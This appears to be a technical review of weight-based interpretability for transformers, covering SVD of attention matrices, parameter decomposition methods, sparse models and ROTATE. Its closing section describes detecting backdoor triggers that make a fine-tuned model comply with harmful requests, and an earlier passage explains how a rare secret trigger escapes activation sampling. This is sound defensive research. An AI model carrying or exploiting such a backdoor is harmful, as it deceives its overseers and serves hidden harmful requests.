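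The formal result is narrower than the description suggests, because the covariance correction is built into the target. In a plane, no linear readout can respond to $w_1$ and ignore both $w_2$ and $w_3$, so a head can't attend strictly according to whether $w_1$ is present. Franco and colleagues therefore generate the target attention from the matrix in the formula, which is the closest linear approximation in the least-squares sense, and prove that training recovers this matrix and no other. The experiments are better evidence that alignment arises by itself, because their targets depend only on which features are present and how strongly.

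### When features are unevenly spread

In real models some directions are much more crowded than others. As a stand-in for GPT-2 small's features, Franco and colleagues took 24,576 directions from a sparse autoencoder for each layer and computed

$$E = \frac{D}{N}\,\Sigma_X - I,$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of dimensions. The size of $E$ (its largest effect on a vector of length one) would be 0 for a perfectly even spread. It was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer.

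A third theorem limits how far the singular vectors can turn when the spread is slightly uneven. But if the query and key features are equally uneven, the theorem gives no restriction once $E$ exceeds about 0.11, which is roughly a hundredth of the smallest value of $E$ in GPT-2, so the evidence for realistic features comes from an experiment.

The experiment again used 20 features in 10 dimensions. The eight features the head needed started perpendicular to each other and to the other 12. Franco and colleagues stretched all the features along one random direction, froze them, and trained only the head. For each of the eight features, they recorded the highest cosine with any singular vector on its side of the QK matrix. The average stayed above 0.75 even when the unevenness was close to GPT-2's maximum.

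A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. Even a random vector in ten dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular directions. The experiment therefore shows that some alignment remains, but not that each singular vector cleanly isolates a feature. It also stretched only one direction, whereas real features may be uneven in many.

Multiplying each singular vector by the feature covariance undoes the correction, and this improved the match considerably. But the covariance isn't in the head's weights, and estimating it requires knowing the features or having a good substitute for them, such as a sparse autoencoder. Franco and colleagues also warn that some singular vectors in real models may align with a crowded direction instead of any one feature.

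### More features than the head has dimensions

An attention head that has to match more pairs of query and key features than it has dimensions can't have a separate singular vector for each pair. Franco and colleagues tested heads of dimension 5 with 5 to 10 pairs, and heads of dimension 10 with 10 to 20 pairs. The pairs with the highest target scores still had their own singular vectors, while those with the lowest scores mostly shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head can't separate the features on that shared vector, so it may match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another.

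This failure is milder than the counting argument suggests, because most singular vectors still represent one feature. But most features don't have their own singular vector. If a head of dimension 10 has to match 20 pairs, at most nine pairs can each have their own singular vector, and the other 11 have to share the last one. The singular vectors that represent a single pair would then cover less than half of what the head does.

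*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* found a less orderly result in a different toy head. The head had to find the token whose two hidden variables matched those of the query, and each variable had several independent coordinates. The head kept the coordinates separate when it had enough dimensions for all of them, but otherwise it compressed the two variables together, and coordinates of one interacted with coordinates of the other. Franco and colleagues gave their pairs steadily declining target scores, which may be why only the weakest pairs overlapped. The declining scores also prevented ties between singular values. It is not known how often real heads run out of dimensions.

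### How far the reply carries over

In the toy model, the researchers chose which features the head should match, so they could check the singular vectors against them. No such list of features exists for a real model, so the evidence there is indirect. Attention scores in Pythia and GPT-2 often depend on only a few singular terms, as one would expect if singular vectors matched features. However, the largest contributions in Pythia often came from the smallest singular values, whereas in the toy model the singular values follow the importance of the features. If Pythia's heads also put their leftover features on the last singular vector, some of those contributions could come from mixtures of features.

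The toy features are also common, each present 52 per cent of the time by default in the robustness tests. Alignment persisted as this frequency was lowered, until at about 4 per cent the pairs occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. Many features of real text are far rarer, though real models also train on far more data. The result held for different numbers of features, head dimensions and random starting weights. It also held in a small test with rotary position embeddings, using the QK matrix for distance zero.

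Training a toy model with a single head can keep all other features out of the directions that head uses, but a real model has hundreds of heads sharing one residual stream, so the features one head uses can't be perpendicular to those of every other head. It may be enough for the features each head uses to be nearly perpendicular to one another. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with the features in each set always occurring together, the features within each set became nearly perpendicular and overlapped only with those in the other set. A head that reads just one such set could have clean singular vectors even though the model as a whole is in superposition.

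The theorems cover only QK matrices. Similar reasoning might apply to an OV matrix that moves a few features, but MLPs differ because GPT-2 has four neurons per residual dimension, so the neurons' read directions can't all be perpendicular. The three-feature matrix followed by a ReLU is in effect a tiny MLP of this kind. Each of its rows isolates one feature, but the SVD obscures these features. Real neurons often seem to respond to mixtures of features too, so examining single neurons instead doesn't solve the problem.

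A commenter on Millidge and Black's post predicted from this that singular vectors would be clearest in attention heads, less clear in MLPs and least clear in the token embeddings, because larger matrices have to handle more overlapping features. GPT-2's heads have clearer themes than its MLPs, but that could also be because GPT-2 has far more heads than MLPs.

### Averages of related features

Millidge and Black accepted that the SVD can't recover a dense packing of features, but they suggested that if the model places related features close together, a singular vector might represent a useful average of them. For example, suppose a matrix reads ten sport features with equal strength, every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and each feature has its own output. The top read direction is their average, with a singular value of 2.35 and a cosine of 0.74 with each feature, so the SVD finds the topic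 reliably. The other nine singular values are all 0.71, so their directions are arbitrary, and no singular vector isolates an individual feature.

This would explain why clear topics tend to appear near the top of the spectrum and unreadable lists further down. It would also mean that a direction with a sports list represents a family of features, and that the distinctions within the family, such as between players and results, are spread over directions that look like noise.

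There is some evidence that models place related features together. In the toy models, features that occurred together ended up side by side if there wasn't room to make them perpendicular. With even less room, two such features $a$ and $b$ merged into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and the model lost the difference between them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports clusters of verbs, proper names and sports terms in autoencoders under strong compression. The overlap within a cluster is only partly interference, because when one feature is present the others are more likely to be present too.

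### Features spread across several heads

Analyzing one head's SVD also assumes that the head is the right unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, predicts superposition across attention heads, where many attentional features are packed into the same set of heads. Adler's *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that a model might divide its work among many small heads because this reduces interference between features.

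The SVD of a single head can fail to isolate a feature that is spread over several heads, even if the heads have plenty of dimensions. Suppose two heads attend with full weight to the same token, whose vector is $x$, and have the OV matrices $S + N$ and $S - N$. Together they write $2Sx$, so $N$ has no effect on the output, but the SVD of either matrix describes a mixture of $S$ and $N$. One could decompose the sum of the two matrices instead, but $N$ cancels only where both heads attend equally, which depends on the text.

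*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) objects that the SVD can't identify mechanisms in superposition, and that it handles one layer at a time while a mechanism may span several. The first objection has led researchers to decompositions with more components than the matrix's rank, such as the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

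## Can weights be split into more parts than their rank allows?

Without the orthogonality that limits the SVD to as many directions as the rank, one can write a matrix as a sum of any number of rank-one terms. The matrix $M$ from the previous section, which reads three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, has rank two, but it is also the sum of three terms:

$$M = e_1 w_1^T + e_2 w_2^T + e_3 w_3^T .$$

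Here $e_i$ is the output for feature $i$, so each term reads one feature and writes to one output.

Infinitely many other sums also give $M$, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer this one. Parameter decomposition, a group of methods developed since 2025, looks for a sum in which the network needs as few terms as possible on any one input. Suppose a ReLU follows $M$ and the input is $w_2$. The full matrix gives $(-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0,1,0)$. Removing all or part of the first and third terms doesn't change this result, so only the second term matters. The SVD needs both of its terms for the same input. With the axes as read directions, the first term alone gives $(0, 0.25, 0.25)$ after the ReLU, and the second alone gives $(0, 0.75, 0)$.

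The best sum also depends on which inputs occur. If the first two features always appeared together and equally strongly, one term could handle both. These methods decompose weights but need text to choose the parts, so their results aren't evidence from the weights alone.

### Three requirements

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements. The parts must add up to the weights, few of them should matter on any one input, and each should be simple. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed later in 2025 and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in 2026. They keep the requirements but build them into training differently:

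| Requirement | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts add up to the weights | Penalty on the difference | Penalty on the difference | Penalty on the difference, plus an extra part that holds the remainder |
| Few matter on any input | Keep the $k$ parts with the highest gradient scores | Penalty on learned importance scores, checked by random removals | As in SPD, with worst-case removals as well |
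| Each part is simple | Penalty that pushes each part towards low rank | Every part has rank one | Rank one, plus a penalty on parts that matter often |

In APD, every part is a complete set of weights for the whole network, so a thousand parts take a thousand times the network's memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD also found the right parts only if the researcher chose $k$ well, which requires knowing in advance how many parts an input uses. They add that APD used gradients to estimate each part's contribution, and that such estimates are often poor.

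SPD solves the memory problem by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one parts, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$, with more parts than the rank if necessary. Instead of a fixed $k$, it learns an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each part on each input $x$:

1. A small network predicts $g_c(x)$ from how strongly the part's read direction responds.
2. A random mask $m_c$ is drawn between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A part with importance 1 stays whole, while a part with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
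3. The model runs with $W' = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^T$ in place of $W$, and training compares its output with the original.

Leaving out a version of the middle term that masks one layer at a time, the loss for a single matrix is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^T\Big\|_F^2 \;+\; \beta_1\, D\big(f(x|W'),\, f(x|W)\big) \;+\; \beta_2 \sum_c g_c(x)^p .$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and the constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $p$ are positive. The first term makes the parts add up to the original weights. The third lowers the importance scores, and the second keeps them from falling too far, because removing a part the model needs would change the output. The loss has no term for simplicity because every part already has rank one. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used to test APD, including one with superposition, and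 in two harder models on which APD struggled.

### Worst-case removals

With thousands of parts, random masks will seldom include the few combinations that do serious damage. VPD, which Goodfire published in May 2026 in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore also searches for these combinations. Before each update to the parts, it adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. The search can only mask parts that the importance network has marked as wholly or partly removable.

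This is much stricter than deleting all the unimportant parts at once. If two parts cancel each other on some input, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone changes the output, so both must count as important under VPD. The stricter rule also prevents the method from creating a separate part for every training text and marking only that part as important there. Such parts would reproduce the output perfectly without reflecting how the network works. They fail under VPD's rule because the search can switch on the parts created for other texts, which changes the output.

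VPD's other addition deals with rank-one parts that combine two unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms write in the same direction $u$, their sum is $u(v_1 + v_2)^T$, which also has rank one. VPD penalises how often a part matters, and the penalty rises slightly faster than the frequency, so a part that matters on 10 per cent of tokens is penalised more than two parts that matter on 5 per cent each are together.

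### A decomposed language model

The Goodfire researchers trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. VPD had 38,912 parts available but used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

An SVD of the same matrices would return up to 18,432 terms, since each matrix has a rank of at most 768. VPD could have used more parts than the rank allows, but overall it used little more than half as many. The MLP matrices in the first and last layers may be exceptions, because those layers have about 3,500 parts each. In this model, the freedom to choose non-orthogonal directions probably mattered more than the freedom to choose many. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the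 same, so a shortage of available parts doesn't explain the low count.

The parts reproduce the model only approximately:

| What runs | Loss | Share of the model's training after which it had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

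The last row is the one to compare with the figure of 205 parts per token. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to a perplexity of 18.9, versus 15.0 for the original model, so the short description leaves out a fair amount of what the model learned.

To test how readable the parts are, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part matters and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The parts did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1. This cutoff is reasonable because it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. However, the test shows only that the texts have something in common, which is weaker than showing that a particular label is right.

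### Attention across heads

VPD's most useful results concern attention, where the SVD of a single head can't separate a computation that several heads share. VPD decomposes the query matrices of all the heads in a layer together, so one part can span them all. Let a query part have the read direction $v$ and the write direction $u$, with $u^h$ the piece of $u$ that belongs to head $h$, and use primes for a key part. The pair adds

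$$v\,\big(u^h \cdot R_\tau\, u'^h\big)\, v'^T$$

to the head's QK matrix at distance $\tau$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation from the position embedding. Only the number in brackets depends on the head and the distance. The read directions stay the same, which avoids the problem that rotary embeddings cause for the SVD.

The arbitrary split between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also matters much less for VPD than for the SVD, because VPD evaluates parts mainly by their effect on the model's output.

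The second layer used only 15 query parts and 48 key parts. One pair, a query part and a key part, is responsible for attention to recent tokens in most of the six heads. Both parts matter on nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other changed average attention very little. The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the most recent of these boundaries.

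A more specialised pair links forms of "to be" and similar verbs to an earlier "it". The query part responds to most such verbs but usually matters only when they follow words like "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there are". The pair is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six parts or 150?

The researchers then looked for the parts behind a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They first searched without the worst-case test for a small set of parts, and found six that form two pathways. One carries femaleness from "princess", and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. With only those six parts active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

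The six parts are enough to produce "her", but a worst-case choice of masks for the other parts brought its probability below 0.0005. The six don't include whatever keeps the rest of the network from producing something else. A search with the worst-case test kept 150 parts, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. *Beyond Components* did not apply this test to its masks over singular directions, so the sets of directions it found may also be too small.

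It is unclear how strict the test should be. VPD's parts withstand a short search fairly well: after 20 steps of gradient ascent, the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83. After 160 steps, it reaches 25. Some of this divergence may come from chance overlaps among weights the model isn't using, which a long enough search can always exploit. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to survive every search, but they expect theirs could be considerably more robust.

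They also edited the model by hand. One MLP part matters mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Pointing its write direction at the token "o" made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked an easy case. But the edit worked without training, which is some evidence that the part's label is accurate.

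### Cost and limits of VPD

VPD takes much more computation than an SVD because it has to train the parts and a separate importance network on text, with several steps of gradient ascent for every update. The parts alone contain at least twice as many numbers as the 28 million weights they decompose. Goodfire wants to make the method more efficient before applying it to larger models, and suggests saving computation by decomposing a model for a narrow set of texts.

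VPD also assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. VPD can still find a mechanism that is always active, as the pair for recent tokens shows. But if several circuits in one layer were all active on every token, there would be no input on which the model could do without one of them, and VPD would have trouble telling them apart.

The diagrams of how parts influence each other are a further simplification. They summarise each nonlinear interaction as a single number that holds for one prompt, so one can't use them to calculate the model's output.

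### Training models with mostly zero weights

A single weight is also a rank-one part, which reads one coordinate and writes to another. A matrix has as many of these parts as it has nonzero entries, usually far more than its rank. In an ordinary transformer, this split is useless for interpretation because individual residual stream coordinates have no particular meaning. If nearly all the weights are zero, however, the coordinates are not arbitrary, because most rotations would replace the zeros with nonzero weights.

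In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, and they gradually kept fewer entries. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

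One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues think that one could understand the circuit without choosing a task first. They doubt this for a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose main components have 283 connections. But they understood that circuit well enough to predict that a very long list would hide the nesting, because the circuit averages over the whole context. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

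#### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can tell when a single MLP weight matters:

1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most.
2. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
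3. They removed the weight everywhere except where the rule held, and measured how much of the damage this repaired.

If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds, the repaired share is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A rule passes if this share is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else repairs at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules like "always". For the strictest score, the rule had to pass reliably, on average, over ten new samples of text. The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights in the sample:

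| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the ordinary models, consistent with the middle column. The last column is more reliable, because a single sample of text makes many rules look better than they are, especially in the ordinary models.

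The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training clearly raised the share of weights that a rule can describe. This may be partly because a sparse model has fewer weights, so each has a larger effect that is easier to measure. Even so, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed it. Some of the weights that failed may have functions that the rules can't express, since most rules only check one token or its neighbour.

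A rule also describes only when a weight matters, so what the weight contributes in those cases still needs explaining. The results are most informative for weights that belong to one neuron. In the Python model, a neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and their rules separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

#### The price in capability

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Larger models improve the trade-off, but nobody has yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

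To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors at every layer. Changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

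## How does reading weights compare with reading activations?

A layer's weights determine its output for every possible input, while its activations show only what it did on the texts that someone ran through it. Each misses something on its own, and many methods, including VPD, combine the two.

A layer with two dimensions is enough to make them disagree. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

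and let the inputs vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The SVD puts the first axis on top, with a singular value of 10. But the outputs along that axis have a standard deviation of only $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ and so a variance of 0.01, compared with 1 along the second axis. The top singular direction carries about 1 per cent of the output variance.

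Activations can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose one token in a million contains a secret trigger that adds 5 to the input along the first axis. The output along that axis then jumps to about 50, far larger than anything the layer normally produces. But the trigger raises the axis's share of the output variance only from about 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, and a sample of 100,000 tokens would probably not contain it.

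### Weighting the matrix by its inputs

A compromise is to decompose $W C^{1/2}$ instead of $W$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs and $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$. This is a data-weighted SVD:

$$W C^{1/2} = \sum_i \tau_i\, a_i b_i^T .$$

In the example, $W C^{1/2}$ has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal, so the second axis moves to the top. In general, if the inputs have mean zero, the covariance of the outputs is

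$$W C W^T = \sum_i \tau_i^2\, a_i a_i^T .$$

The $a_i$ are therefore the main directions in which the layer's output varies, and $\tau_i^2$ is the variance along each. Keeping the first $k$ terms gives the rank-$k$ replacement for $W$ with the smallest average squared error on these inputs.

The layer writes an amount $(W^T a_i)\cdot x$ along $a_i$, so the read vector to translate into tokens is $W^T a_i$, not $b_i$. These read vectors generally aren't perpendicular.

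The data-weighted SVD also depends on the text and the earlier layers, as well as the matrix. If $W$ is the identity, the plain SVD correctly treats all directions alike, while the data-weighted SVD returns the main directions of the inputs. The data-weighted SVD also leaves the trigger's direction at the bottom of the list.

Franco and colleagues instead keep a head's ordinary singular vectors and project activations onto them, which requires running the model once per prompt. They contrast this with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in activations. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, while a head's singular vectors at least come from the matrix that computes its attention scores.

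### ROTATE

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions that each have a clear token list. They call these directions vocabulary channels. ROTATE doesn't use singular vectors, and its search needs no text.

The search relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For a direction $v$ with token scores $z = W_U v$, mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

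$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac1p\sum_{t}\Big(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\Big)^4 - 3,$$

where $p$ is the vocabulary size. Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 0. If 50 tokens out of 50,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 995. If the direction mixes two such concepts equally, so that 100 tokens share the high score, it falls to about 495. High kurtosis should therefore be a sign that a direction represents one concept. (Varimax also rewards a few large entries, but it rotates a whole set of directions together.)

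Avrahamy and colleagues tested this idea on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding single concepts. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo 7B. The test is partly circular, since those neurons stood out for their clear token lists. In another model, OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis was near zero at the start of training and rose sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learned.

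#### The search

For a neuron with weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for an orthogonal matrix $R$ such that $v = Rw$ minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) \;+\; 1-\cos(v,w).$$

The first part rewards a sharply peaked token list, and the second penalises moving away from the neuron. Without the penalty, the search could settle on any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. Despite the method's name, $R$ is a reflection, $I - 2hh^T/\|h\|^2$, with a learned vector $h$. A single reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so using one doesn't restrict the search.

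Neurons often respond to several concepts, so ROTATE repeats the search:

1. Start from a random $h$ and adjust it by gradient descent. The result is one channel.
2. Find the tokens whose scores are more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean.
3. Set those tokens' scores to zero in all later rounds, so that the search has to find other tokens.
4. Repeat, for 50 rounds in the main experiments.

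Glitch tokens need masking before the first round, because their extreme lengths would otherwise draw the search toward them. The masking in step 3 is also essential. Without it, 20 rounds returned nearly the same channel each time and accounted for only 19 per cent of the neuron's length, compared with 78 per cent with masking. Rerunning ROTATE from different random starts gave similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

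The channels don't just reorder the neuron's own token list. In a check on 20 neurons, a channel's top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in that list. But random tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the list gives almost no evidence that these tokens are related to the neuron. Evidence for the channels therefore has to come from how the neuron behaves on real text.

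#### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and decomposed each neuron's gate vector. To measure faithfulness, they had a language model describe each channel, then write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

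A second score, completeness, measures how much of the neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For each text that strongly activates the neuron, a judge model had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from a list of five, so random guessing would score 0.20.

For comparison, they took features from published sparse autoencoders and kept the 15 most aligned with each neuron. They described these in two ways, and the table shows the better result for each layer:

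| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Across both kinds of description, the SAE features had a faithfulness of 0.33 to 0.49, compared with 0.46 to 0.71 for ROTATE. ROTATE found its channels without using text, but the language model that described them was given texts that activated them as well as their top tokens, so the comparison isn't purely between weights and activations. One of the SAE versions got its descriptions in the same way, so the activating texts can't explain the whole gap.

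The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons, and they supplied 15 features per neuron, compared with ROTATE's 50 channels. A fairer comparison would use a dictionary trained on the inputs that activate each neuron.

Avrahamy and colleagues also chose layers where the vocabulary is a good coordinate system. In a sweep over more layers, ROTATE's faithfulness varied little across Gemma's layers (0.43 to 0.47) but was lower in Llama's early layers, at about 0.50. Completeness fell to 0.36 in layer 8 of Llama and 0.37 in layer 24 of Gemma. The sweep doesn't include the SAEs.

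Simpler weight-only methods failed. One cut the neuron's own token list into successive groups of 50 and treated each group as a channel. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness, far below guessing, so the judge usually preferred a description from another neuron. FastICA, a standard algorithm that also looks for non-normal directions, scored 0.25 and 0.18. These tests covered only 20 to 40 Gemma neurons, but they suggest that a plain token list is a poor description of an MLP neuron. The comparison didn't include the singular vectors of the gate matrix.

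#### Removing channels

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate vector. The neuron's activation dropped close to zero on texts they had assigned to the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. Part of this result is expected, because they assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product, and that dot product also determines how much the activation drops.

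The test on write vectors is more independent. A neuron's write vector was inserted into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given, and tokens from a channel's list were counted in the answers. Removing the channel cut the frequency of these tokens by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with large variation.

A judge model compared ROTATE's description of a neuron, which combines 25 channels from each of the neuron's two read vectors, with descriptions based on activating texts. It preferred ROTATE's in most comparisons. ROTATE's lead over the strongest activation-based method was largest on texts ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activated the neuron, where it won 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, it was nearly level with another baseline that combined activating texts with token lists.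 We would expect this pattern if descriptions based on the strongest examples miss a neuron's more moderate responses.

### The case against activations alone

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations rather than the features the model computes with. Their simplest example is a model with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve. Even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated, the curve shows up in its activations, and an SAE will learn features for it.

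*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual scores for SAE features, which measure how well an explanation of a feature matches its activations, don't separate trained models from random ones. A likely reason is that much of the structure in text survives even random weights.

As another example, suppose that a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn the four combinations, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. The activations alone don't show which description matches the model, because that depends on what later layers read.

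The example most relevant to weight analysis is an MLP with ten neurons that approximates $x^2$. Its activations vary in several directions, but only one direction affects the output. An SAE or a principal component analysis of the activations need not find that direction, but an SVD of the output matrix gives it directly because the matrix has rank one.

The advantage disappears in a more realistic layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine 80,000 such functions sharing 40,000 neurons and writing to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. The output matrix then has at most 10,000 singular directions for 80,000 functions, so superposition prevents the SVD from separating them too.

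In the discussion below the post, the authors agree that theirs is "not a knockdown argument". It is also narrower than the title suggests, because they exclude transcoders and other methods that use information from several layers, though they think current versions have similar problems. One commenter replied that you can test whether the model uses an SAE feature by changing it and watching the output. The authors answered that such a test can show that a feature has some effect, but not that it is the exact direction the model uses. Another commenter replied that "red square" is still useful to know about, even if the model stores "red" and "square" separately.

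### What weights alone miss

A third commenter argued for reading activations, saying that weights have no meaning without data. You can know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Token lists partly answer this objection, since the vocabulary links directions to words, but they don't help with image models or properties that have no word.

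Weights also don't determine which of a component's possible behaviours a text will trigger, so MAPS can't predict when a head will copy names, and Xue and Andrzejak's method needs recorded activations. In MLPs the nonlinearity adds to the problem, as neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B illustrates. ROTATE found gate channels for "until" and "negative", and write channels for words such as "positive" and "waiting". What the neuron does with them depends on the sign of its output:

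- In code that compares positive and negative quantities, the neuron's output is positive (2.76), and it promotes "negative" and "positive".
- In "it wasn't until 1817", the output is −4.53. This reverses the write vector, so the neuron promotes the words at its other end, such as "wasn't" and "waiting".

All the lists come from the weights, but Avrahamy and colleagues needed the neuron's inputs on actual sentences to work out which lists go together. They also note that ROTATE can't find functions unrelated to the vocabulary, such as tracking position or regulating the model's confidence.

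### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Weight analysis is most useful when someone has changed a model and won't say how. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the difference,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T .$$

The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights for the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix in every layer, and keeps the top 20 write directions of each difference. The subtraction cancels everything the model learned before fine-tuning, which removes much of the mixing that makes ordinary singular vectors hard to interpret.

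They then monitor the model as it runs, recording the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations so far. They flag any input whose similarity falls outside this range. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the $n$-th input sets a new minimum or maximum for a given direction with probability at most $2/n$, so with $t$ directions the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

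The main test was on backdoors, which are secret triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered conversations, with false alarm rates below 1 per cent. In the ninth, where the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to those words also appearing in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. The result was much better with different trigger words.

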